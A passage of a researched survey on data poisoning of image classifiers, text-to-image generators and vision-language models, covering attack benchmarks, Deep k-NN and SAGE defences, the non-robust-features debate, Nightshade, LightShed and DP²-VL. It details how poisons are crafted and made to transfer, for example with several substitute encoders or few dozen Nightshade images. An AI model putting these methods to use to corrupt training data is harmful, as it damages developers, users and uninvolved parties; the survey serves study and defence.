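Average success rates also hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to attack 100 aeroplane images, aiming at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The average success rate was 79%. The attack succeeded in every trial for about 59% of the 900 image-class pairs, but in less than 40% of trials for 17% of them. Images that an unpoisoned network classified consistently throughout training were harder to poison.

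### The attacks on equal terms

Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark because each attack had been tested with its own networks, data and budget. They capped all changes at 8/255, chose targets and base images at random, and gave the attacker only one trained network. In tests with a frozen encoder, they trained the encoder and the last layer on different images. Each cell gives the result for CIFAR-10 first, then the result for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

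| Attack | Frozen encoder, known to attacker | Frozen encoder, unknown | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% / 49% | 7% / 2% | 1.3% / 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% / 14% | 7% / 1% | 0.7% / 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% / 100% | 8.5% / 10.5% | 2.3% / 44% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% / 32% |

Bullseye Polytope was by far the strongest attack against a known encoder, but no attack did well against an unknown one. Surrounding the target with poisons didn't make up for crafting them on only one network. Bullseye Polytope's lead over Witches' Brew on TinyImageNet is uncertain, because each success rate comes from only 25 trials and has a standard error of nine or ten percentage points.

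Further tests suggest that using several substitute networks mattered more than surrounding the target. With 250 poisons among 2,500 images, using several networks raised the success rate against an unknown encoder from 17% to 69% for feature collision and from 5% to 37% for Convex Polytope. Feature collision, the older attack, did better here, but 250 poisons is as many images as the training set holds for an entire class. With 50 poisons, both attacks reached only about 20%, even with several networks.

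For the collision family, then, a frozen public encoder such as CLIP's is a large advantage.

### Deep k-NN: asking the neighbours

A poison that matches a frog's features but has the label "ship" will have mostly frogs around it in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this to find poisons before training. For each training image, the defence finds the k images with the closest features and discards the image if its label is not the most common one among them.

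k has to be large enough for the frogs to outvote the poisons. If there are five poisons and k is 11, a poison can get at most four of its 11 votes from other poisons. Defenders don't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of the largest class.

The tests of the defence used only sets of poisons that had already fooled an undefended model. The defence removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons along with 0.6% of the clean images, and all 510 Convex Polytope poisons along with 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded after this filtering. A simpler filter, which discards the images furthest from the average of their class, removed 509 of the Convex Polytope poisons but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision poisons.

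The vote becomes unreliable when the target's class has few images. Peri and colleagues found that protection weakened when that class was less than about 70% of the size of the others, and that duplicating its images before the vote restored the protection.

Bullseye Polytope was harder to filter out. In tests by Aghakhani and colleagues with ten poisons among 500 images and k set to 8, it succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 3% for Convex Polytope. Raising k to 22 stopped both attacks almost completely, but also removed about two clean images for every poison. The defence usually failed when poisons outnumbered the images of the target's true class. It also worked less well when the target belonged to none of the training classes, as when the attacker wanted a flower classified as a ship, because there was no cluster of flower images to outvote the poisons. Free-text captions pose a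 related problem because they don't sort images into the fixed classes that the vote requires.

Attacks that work through training give such filters less to detect. Huang and colleagues expected neighbour tests to be less effective against MetaPoison, whose poisons do not gather around the target, but they did not test this. Geiping and colleagues tried a filter for unusual features on their own poisons. Of the 500 images it discarded, 248 were poisons, compared with the 200 expected from discarding images at random. Adding noise to the gradients during training reduced the attack's success rate, but bringing that rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

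The later defence in *SAGE* is more encouraging. It compares training images with a small set that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test of feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Gradient-matching poisons therefore do leave traces in an image's features, but this method needs someone to identify a few poisons first.

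## The 2019 experiments on non-robust features: why invisible changes move the features

Every attack described so far depends on changing a photograph's features while keeping its appearance. The toy example did not explain why training would produce weights that let tiny changes add up. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such weights are useful because photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label. In their view, a network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns along with the shapes and colours that people use. Many researchers had previously attributed the network's sensitivity to flaws such as overfitting, or to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

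### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any rule that turns an image into a single number. Each number in an encoder's output is a feature, and so is a score for how furry an animal looks. They assume two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature f to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. Averaged over images x and their labels,

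E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

A feature is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) calls the left-hand side the feature's robust usefulness. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but has negative robust usefulness. It helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

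In the toy example, the attacker could shift the weighted sum of pixels by twelve times its typical deviation, or 12 after the sum is rescaled to a typical deviation of 1. If the sum's usefulness is 0.5, its robust usefulness is 0.5 − 12 = −11.5, so it is a non-robust feature. Changing every pixel by 0.03 changes the picture's average brightness by at most 0.03. If average brightness typically varies by 0.15 between photographs, the rescaled shift is only 0.2. A usefulness of 0.5 then falls to 0.3, which is still positive, so brightness is a robust feature.

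Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training penalizes features that small changes can reverse.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information by building a training set in which only those features reliably predicted the label.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
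2. For each training image, they picked a class and changed the pixels slightly until the classifier reported that class.
3. They gave the altered image the new class as its label. A deer that the classifier now took for a dog got the label "dog".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The experiments limited the total length of each change to 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. To a person, the training set looks like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels.

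They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class always the next in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

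Random guessing is right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, a second network could not have learned from them to recognise new photographs.

The figure in the last row is lower because the visible content of the training images is matched to the wrong labels. Every picture labelled "dog" shows a deer with a faint dog pattern, so the network can learn to link "dog" to either the deer shape or the pattern. Given an ordinary photograph of a dog, it would predict "dog" if it relied on the pattern, or "frog", the label that pictures of dogs had in training, if it relied on the shape. The network gave the true class for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs and the next class for 16.2%, so it had relied more on the patterns people could not see.

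The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with an adversarially trained classifier. Small changes seldom alter such a classifier's answer, so the alterations added little of the new class's pattern. The new network gave the true class for only 5.8% of test photographs and the next class for 65.5%.

The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one used to make them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images, as one would expect if those designs and the original network used similar patterns.

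### Rebuilding images from their features

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image x, they started from a different image picked at random and changed it to minimise

‖g(new image) − g(x)‖₂,

where g gives the features in an adversarially trained network. The new image received the label of x. Because the starting image was random, whatever remained of it could not help predict the label. Ordinary training on this "robustified" set produced a network that withstood some attacks. A control set, made with the features of an ordinary network, did not.

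| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under attack, total change up to 0.25 | Under attack, total change up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network more robust, so the data must be part of the cause of its weakness. The size of the gain is less certain. In one test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a network trained on robustified images kept an accuracy of only 12.4% under a stronger attack, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 4 steps out of 255.

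The control set is the closest of these experiments to a feature collision. The random starting image corresponds to the base image, and x to the target image. Ilyas and colleagues set no limit on the pixel changes, but the results still tended to look like the starting images. The main difference is that they labeled each result with the target's class, whereas a clean-label attacker uses the base's class. The 87.7% accuracy shows that matching an ordinary network's features can put much usable information about one class into pictures that mostly look like something else.

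### What this implies for a collision

By analogy, a photograph of Biden altered to match the features of a photograph of Trump may contain faint patterns that occur more often in photographs of Trump. The truthful caption would then teach the model to connect those patterns with the name "Biden". This is an inference from experiments on classifiers with about ten broad classes. Ilyas and colleagues did not test CLIP, captions or the identities of individual people.

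A poison aimed at a known, frozen encoder can exploit a quirk of that encoder just as well as a pattern that predicts what photographs show. The difference matters when the victim uses another encoder or continues to train the same one. A second encoder trained on similar photographs is more likely to learn the predictive pattern than to share the first encoder's quirk. Further training is also less likely to remove a response to the predictive pattern, because that response improves accuracy.

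Whether the patterns are useful also matters for defence. An encoder that ignores useful patterns loses information, whereas better training might remove mere quirks without any loss. In the table above, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.3% to 90.8%.

### Adversarial examples with their true labels

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that the relabelling experiment implies a poisoning attack. In that experiment, a network trained on images of deer altered towards "dog" and labelled "dog" learned to recognise ordinary dogs. Class names are arbitrary to the network, so if the altered deer keep the label "deer", it should learn to call ordinary dogs "deer", even though every training label is now correct. Nakkiran calculated from the original experiment's result that a network poisoned this way would make the intended mistake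 on 43.7% of test images.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues carried out this kind of attack in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021). They altered every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8 steps per pixel value, so that an ordinary classifier would misclassify it, and kept the true labels. A new network trained on these images classified only 6.25% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 94.56% after training on clean images. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%.

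The network correctly classified 99.99% of the altered images it was trained on, but only about 6% of the unaltered versions. When Fowl and colleagues altered images of dogs towards "cat", the network trained on them classified ordinary cats as dogs. A collision poison is meant to cause the same kind of error, with the cat as the original concept and the dog as the destination concept. Relabelling the altered images with the classes the first classifier assigned them raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%, which supports Ilyas and colleagues' explanation.

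On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, consistent alterations lowered accuracy much more than inconsistent ones. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 36.6% when each image could move towards any wrong class, and to 1.5% when all the images of a class moved towards the same wrong class. Fowl and colleagues suggest that without a fixed assignment, the alterations concentrate on a few classes and give the network little that distinguishes one label from another. An attacker who always pairs Trump's features with Biden's name creates a similarly consistent association.

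In these experiments, unlike in a collision attack, Fowl and colleagues altered the whole training set. When they left half of CIFAR-10 clean, accuracy was 92.2%, almost the same as the 92.5% from training on the clean half alone. The correctly labelled, unaltered cat images outweighed the poisoned ones. An attack on a vision-language model presumably faces less competition from clean images if the training data contain few photographs of the original concept. Average accuracy over ten classes would also hardly reveal an attack on one concept.

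Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial training was the only defence that worked well, restoring accuracy to 83%. Accuracy stayed below 16% when they blurred the images, added random noise or mixed images together.

### Bugs as well as features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, with replies. Nakkiran's comment included a counterexample, made by altering images so that one network would assign them a chosen wrong class while ten others, trained from different random weights, still classified them correctly. The alterations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but almost never fooled a newly trained one. A new network trained on the altered images learned almost nothing about the chosen classes. The figures below are for changes of at most 8 steps per pixel value, with the next class in the list as the new label.

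| Method of altering the images | Newly trained network fooled | After relabelling: true class on ordinary photographs | After relabelling: next class on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard projected gradient descent | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

So adversarial examples can also exploit quirks of a single network, which Nakkiran calls bugs. The standard method's results also weaken part of the original finding. At this larger budget, the new network's predictions matched the visible objects more often (40.4%) than the faint patterns (23.7%). Networks evidently can learn from non-robust features, but whether they rely more on those features than on visible objects depends on how the images are made.

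Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no non-robust features on any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images have wrong labels. A simple classifier can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Yet a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels gave different answers for almost all test images after a change of 0.01. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised those labels.

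Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also took the counterexample as support, since the alterations that did not transfer to other networks were also the ones from which networks learned nothing.

A collision may exploit both. Feature collisions transfer poorly to unfamiliar encoders, which suggests that much of each collision depends on quirks of the encoder used to make it.

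### Leakage and copying

Two other comments offered different explanations for the relabelling result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that a small alteration can also add a trace of a robust feature. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. The shift does not change the feature's sign, but if the labels are random, shifting it consistently towards the assigned label gives the network a signal to learn from. Goh estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version.

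This reduces how much of the random-label result can be attributed to non-robust features, but it does not explain the result of the other version, in which the new class is always the next in the list. There, the robust features point strongly to the wrong answer, and a slight shift cannot reverse them. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed that version partly to rule out leakage.

Eric Wallace suggested that the second network might be learning from the first through its labels, a process called distillation. He showed that networks can learn from mislabelled data in other settings too. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was consistent with their claim, because any patterns the second network learns must be useful if they work on new photographs. Fowl and colleagues later tested a related possibility, that the new network merely learns from the labels where the first network's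 decision boundaries lie. They used their CIFAR-10 classifier to label photographs of house numbers, then trained a new network on them. It was far less accurate than a network trained on relabelled CIFAR-10 images, so the altered images must have carried much of the information.

### Other ways of training an encoder

All the networks in these experiments learned from class labels. CLIP instead learned to match images with captions, a form of contrastive training. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features remain useful when the training method changes.

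They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 as Ilyas and colleagues did, using networks trained on labels. They then trained new encoders on each version with four methods: ordinary labels, contrastive training, filling in hidden parts of images, and removing noise from images. They trained a final classification layer on top of each encoder and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs as a share of what the same method achieved with the original data.

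With contrastive training, the robust version of CIFAR-10 gave 79% of the normal accuracy, while the non-robust version gave 43%. The gap was wider on TinyImageNet, where the non-robust version gave 65% with ordinary labels but less than 15% with either contrastive training or noise removal. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts particular to one training method rather than "real" features.

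That conclusion seems too broad. The non-robust images mostly show their random starting pictures, with only a faint pattern that matches the label. The contrastive encoders in these tests were trained without the labels, to give two altered copies of the same picture similar features. That training did little to favor a faint pattern over an obvious object. The result shows that such encoders do not pick up the brittle patterns of a label-trained network, but they may still have brittle patterns of their own. Li and colleagues found that their contrastive encoders were also easy to attack.

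Li and colleagues' transfer tests matter more for poisoning. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder would therefore do better with substitutes trained the same way than with substitutes of the same design. This probably applies to vision-language models too, but Li and colleagues did not test it. CLIP's contrastive training uses captions, which name objects much as labels do, so its brittle patterns might resemble those of networks trained on labels or those of networks trained by other methods.

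### Patterns that people can recognise

The usual reading of the 2019 result is that people cannot use non-robust features at all. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, suggests that human vision may be too coarse to detect them, or that people may be unable to grasp fine detail spread across a whole image. In the Distill discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer described networks that learn to classify images that look meaningless to people, using fine detail alone.

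Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found that people can recognise some of the patterns. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they made 2,700 perturbations, using 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. They then averaged the perturbations and amplified the result. The random-looking parts mostly cancelled, and outlines appeared, such as a shark's. People who saw only the averaged perturbation chose the correct class from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

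These patterns also caused much of the loss in accuracy. Averaged perturbations confined to the object lowered the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. Perturbations confined to the background lowered it only to between 61% and 69%, even though the background covered a larger area.

The people in this test named patterns that had been isolated and amplified, so the result does not mean that they would notice anything in an altered photograph. Later experiments on people address that question directly. The 80.7% also comes from attacks that only had to make the network give a wrong answer. Their perturbations mostly showed a negative of the object in the photograph, which reduced the object's contrast.

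A collision has to imitate a specific target, and the patterns were fainter when the changes had one. When Menn and colleagues altered an image of a hen towards "cock", the crest became larger and redder, and a Siamese cat altered towards "tiger" gained stripes. For unrelated classes, such as a car and a snake, different networks produced different changes, which tended to cancel out when averaged.

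These findings, together with the traces of fish in Zhu and colleagues' hook photographs, suggest a trade-off for the attacker. Patterns that mean nothing to people can be enough to match the features of one known encoder, but a poison image that works across many encoders may have to look more like the target.

Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable patterns partly explain the relabelling result, because the altered images would contain traces of the class named by their new label. This explanation resembles Goh's leakage and has the same difficulty accounting for the version of the experiment in which the visible object consistently contradicts the label.

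### Superposition: more concepts than dimensions

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its feature space has dimensions by giving each concept a direction. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, and the presence of one concept slightly changes the reading for others.

Suppose 100 unrelated concepts each overlap with "Trump" by 0.1. Ordinary photographs contain few of these concepts at once, so the interference stays small. But an attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 raises the reading for "Trump" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the pixel example.

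*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small networks with a controlled number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions than classes, the perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched the best attack predicted from the overlaps (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). With one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without also changing the true answer.

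The same experiments suggest that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their concepts similarly. When the inputs for different classes were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged their concepts differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a full-sized image classifier, they estimated the number of active concepts using a separate network trained to identify them. Attacks using projected gradient descent raised this estimate from about 126 to 351 in the classifier's last stage. They could not vary superposition directly there, so they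 could not measure how much of the classifier's vulnerability came from it.

This account changes the meaning of "non-robust". Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittle patterns to the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust or brittle depending on how the network stores it. The two accounts are compatible, because the data influence how the network arranges its concepts. Gorton and Lewis also explain the relabelling result this way. They suggest that the altered images contain interfering mixtures of patterns that are useful in themselves.

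Superposition is a plausible cause of collisions in CLIP, which was trained on captions covering far more concepts than the 1,024 numbers it produces for each square of an image. When concepts outnumber dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same features. Adding small amounts of many unrelated concepts to a photograph of Biden could then give it the features of a photograph of Trump. However, neither group tested collisions or vision-language models, and the effect may be weaker in networks with more dimensions per concept. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed a CIFAR-10 classifier's features into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was only 0.16.

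## Nightshade: feature matching used by artists against image generators

The attacks on classifiers caused mistakes within a fixed list of labels. Nightshade can target almost any word because it applies feature matching to images with captions. It attacks text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written prompt. Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago first posted Nightshade in October 2023. They also released it as a program for artists who object to companies training such models on their work without permission.

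### How a generator learns the wrong picture for a word

Stable Diffusion and similar generators do not learn from pixels directly. An encoder first compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, which corresponds to the features in the earlier attacks. The training software mixes random noise into the latent, and the generator learns to predict that noise with the caption as a clue. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, give the training goal, which in words is to

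minimise the average of ‖predicted noise − actual noise‖₂².

A generator that can pick out the noise must be able to estimate, at least roughly, the clean latent. Training therefore teaches it which latents go with which words. Given a prompt, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the words. A decoder then turns the resulting latent into a picture.

Suppose an artist has drawn a dog and wants generators to confuse dogs with cats. Nightshade first has a generator produce a typical picture of a cat, which it uses as the target image and calls the anchor. It then alters the drawing until its latent resembles the anchor's. With F for the encoder and δ for the change to the drawing, Nightshade solves

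minimise ‖F(drawing + δ) − F(anchor)‖₂², subject to a limit on how different the drawing looks.

Styborski and colleagues call this an encoder attack and place Nightshade in that group. The first part is the same squared distance between features that Shafahi and colleagues used. Training then ties the word "dog" in the caption to cat latents, which the decoder turns into pictures of cats.

Nightshade works best when many artists link a word to the same wrong concept. University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* gives the example of altering all images of cars so that models recognize them as cows. Fowl and colleagues likewise found that consistent alterations did far more damage than scattered ones on ImageNet. The guide also tells artists to pick a single word for each image, such as "girl" for a girl in a forest, and to put that word in the caption or near the image. A truthful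 caption is therefore part of the attack, because the poison affects only words that the scraper collects with the image.

### Why fifty images can be enough

A few dozen poisons may affect a generator trained on hundreds of millions of images because only a small share of those images teach it any particular word. The Nightshade team calls this concept sparsity. They counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million images used to train Stable Diffusion. More than 92% of the concepts they counted each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the collection.

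That is still far more than 50, and much of the gap comes from how the team ran its tests. They trained one generator from scratch on a million images. For three others (Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd), they continued training the finished model on 100,000 clean images plus the poisons. A word that appears with 0.04% of images would appear with about 40 of those 100,000. Fifty poisons could therefore outnumber the clean images of the concept in that round, even though the model had already been trained on many thousands of them. The results for these three models apply more directly to updates of an existing generator than to a first training run on hundreds of millions of images.

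The team first tried a cruder attack, adding unaltered pictures with false captions. Against the three finished models, this took about 750 poisons to produce the wrong concept 85% of the time. Nightshade reached a similar rate on SDXL with about 100, and in one case 50 were probably enough to produce a cow for every "car" prompt. Real photographs of cows differ in many ways, so they pull the generator in different directions. Nightshade's anchors come from a generator given a simple prompt, so its poisons are much more consistent with one another.

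The team used a CLIP-based classifier to identify the main subject of each generated image, and counted the attack as successful if that subject was not the prompted one. This standard is looser than the one Xu and colleagues later applied to Trump and Biden, since a malformed animal that is neither dog nor cat also counts as a success. People recruited online also rated how well the images matched their prompts, and their ratings gave broadly similar results.

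Nightshade also transferred between models better than the attacks on classifiers. When the team made the poisons with one generator's encoder and trained a different generator on them, the success rate fell but stayed above 70%. One likely reason is that these encoders were trained to preserve enough of an image for a decoder to rebuild it, so they can differ from each other less than two classifiers can. Nightshade's more visible changes to the images may also have helped.

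### Damage to neighbouring words

Poisoning a generator's training images for "dog" also spoils the pictures it makes for "puppy" and "wolf". Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, attribute this to the structure that related concepts share inside the model. The generator receives each word as a list of numbers, and related words have similar lists, so training on one also changes the pictures it makes for the others.

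Nightshade measured the effect on SDXL. With 100 poisons, the average success rate was about 85% for the poisoned word, 76% for its closest neighbours and 5% for distant words. The 5% is about what an unpoisoned model's ordinary mistakes would produce. The effect can spread between related words that don't look alike. Poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged pictures of dragons and imitations of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, while pictures of chairs came out normally.

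If artists poison many concepts at once, the damage may overlap. According to DailyAI, this can stop a model from producing coherent images for a wide range of prompts. The spread helps artists who want to deter training, because the attack also affects prompts that nobody has poisoned. It also makes an attack on a single word less selective than it appears.

### How much people can see

Nightshade limits visible change with LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two images look to people by comparing their features in a separate network. The published tests capped this score at 0.07. Like the penalty in Poison Frogs, the cap doesn't limit how much any single pixel can change, whereas the later limit of 8/255 does.

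The user study does not show whether people notice the poisons, because participants judged the generators' output. According to the University of Chicago's guide to Nightshade, a higher intensity setting makes the poison stronger but generally makes the changes more visible. The guide suggests a lower setting for artists who mind the changes. A reviewer for The Phoblographer, who tried the tool on photographs, warned that a large dose could visibly alter them.

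The texture bothers some artists more than others. Sumability's *Researchers Develop New Tool to Help Protect Visual Artists' Work*, a summary of the first release, notes that the changes show mainly on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. A faint pattern is harder to see in fur or brushwork than in a plain blue sky. Artists who work in flat colours may also get the weakest protection. Martin and colleagues describe earlier work on removing such patterns by adding noise and then enlarging the image with a model trained to clean it up. Removal was easier on flat pictures than on heavily textured ones, because the pattern was easier to separate from the content.

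### LightShed and other ways to remove the poison

The guide advises artists not to announce that an image contains Nightshade, because model trainers would then leave it out. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that trainers can detect these images without an announcement. Its system identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones.

Nightshade's availability made this possible. Foerster and colleagues could run the program on as many pictures as they liked and compare each result with the original. As Martin and colleagues explain, LightShed uses these examples to train a network that ignores the subject of a picture and reconstructs only the pattern added to it. If the reconstructed pattern contains enough information, measured by its entropy, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the pattern:

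cleaned image = poisoned image − reconstructed pattern.

At a miss rate of 0.02%, one poison in 5,000 gets through. Artists would have to publish about 250,000 poisons of a single concept for 50 to reach the generator. That estimate assumes that the developer runs LightShed on every image and that the images resemble those in the test.

Martin and colleagues studied why software so easily detects a pattern that people barely see. Nightshade's changes follow the content of the picture and concentrate along its main directions of detail, whereas random noise would spread evenly. Applying two protections made the images easier to detect, which is a problem for artists who combine Nightshade with Glaze, the Nightshade team's tool against style imitation. The University of Chicago allows the combination in its guide but warns that the two programs interfere with each other.

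A poison with a less regular structure might block LightShed, but Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* reports that patterns random enough to do so could make the picture unrecognisable to people. Foerster said that her group had considered stronger perturbations but could not guarantee that nobody would break them in another way.

Developers may not need a specialised tool to remove the protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". This removed the protection in eight case studies covering six schemes, and it outperformed specialised attacks in the four cases where they compared the two. More capable editing models generally worked better. The researchers also built the editing model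 into two of the protection methods to make the new patterns resistant to it, but the model still removed them.

Nightshade was not one of the six schemes, so we don't know whether it would resist this treatment. But the reason Pleimling and colleagues give for their success also applies to Nightshade. Editing models learned from huge numbers of clean pictures, and they compress an image to its visually important content before redrawing it, which tends to discard faint patterns. Redrawing also takes a lot of computation because, as Styborski and colleagues point out, a generator has to process the whole dataset before training begins. They propose changing the training instead, by compressing the images as JPEG files, ignoring the background, and training only at high noise levels, where the poison has less influence. They tested this on teaching a generator one new object from a few pictures,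 a much smaller job than the training Nightshade aims to disrupt.

Zhao's team has contested claims of this kind before. For *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the code of an earlier removal method and reported several limits to its effectiveness. Their response concerned Glaze and does not weaken the figures for LightShed. Sumability's summary of the first Nightshade release had already listed the possibility that others would undo its effect over time. Foerster's colleague Phillip Rieger told Fast Company Middle East that they had informed the tools' makers about the weaknesses.

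### Self-defence or sabotage

Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times combined, according to the LightShed project page. An artist interviewed by Scientific American took some comfort in such tools, but the experts the magazine consulted did not consider them a long-term solution. DailyAI reports that Nightshade's developers do not aim to break models, but want to make unlicensed training expensive enough that paying artists becomes the better option. Some critics compare Nightshade to a cyberattack.

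The disagreement has reached a US court in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, where artists suing companies that make image generators chose Zhao as an expert witness. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen v. Stability AI parties dispute over Dr. Ben Zhao’s serving* (2025) describes the poisoning as a form of self-help for artists and also likens it to throwing a monkey wrench into a machine. A magistrate judge barred Zhao from the companies' confidential datasets. In August 2025, the Stability AI defendants opposed the artists' attempt to overturn that decision (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Stability AI defendants oppose Andersen’s attempt to reverse ruling*, 2025).

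The artists' best argument is that they publish their own pictures with honest captions, and a company that leaves those pictures alone suffers no harm. But the poison affects any model trained on the image. Once the image enters a public dataset, it can harm a university group or a hobbyist as easily as the company the artist was targeting, and the damage spreads to words unrelated to that artist's work. A competitor or a vandal could also use 50 altered photographs to spoil a product, with the same feature-matching objective and equally truthful captions.

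LightShed can also be used either by a company to take work that its owner tried to protect, or by a developer to remove poisons planted by someone who isn't protecting their own work. Its makers share the code only for research and say they want to help build stronger protection.

### DP²-VL: hiding a person from a vision-language model

*DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies poisoning to private photographs. Someone could collect a person's pictures from social media, add captions with the person's name, relationships or possessions, and tune a vision-language model on them. Strangers could then upload another photograph of that person and ask the model who it shows. The owner tries to prevent this by altering the pictures before posting them.

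The method resembles feature collision but has no target image. Miao and colleagues take the connector's output features for the photograph, z, and reverse their sign. They then change the pixels, by at most 8/255, to move the features away from z and towards −z. This only has to stop the model from learning to identify the person, whereas matching Trump's photograph to Biden's would teach it a specific misidentification. During tuning, the model learns to associate the person's name with the displaced features. An unaltered photograph does not produce those features, so the model does not give the name.

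They tested the protection on LLaVA-1.5 with ten people and about 25 images of each, divided between tuning and testing. When no images were protected, the tuned model identified the person in 94% of tests with general prompts such as "Describe this image in detail." Protecting every tuning image cut the rate to 2.14%. The rate was 50.69% when 80% of the images were protected, and 66.49% when the prompts asked about the person more directly. Clean images counteracted the altered ones, as in the classifier tests by Fowl and colleagues. This is a serious weakness because photo owners cannot alter pictures that friends have posted or that are already online.

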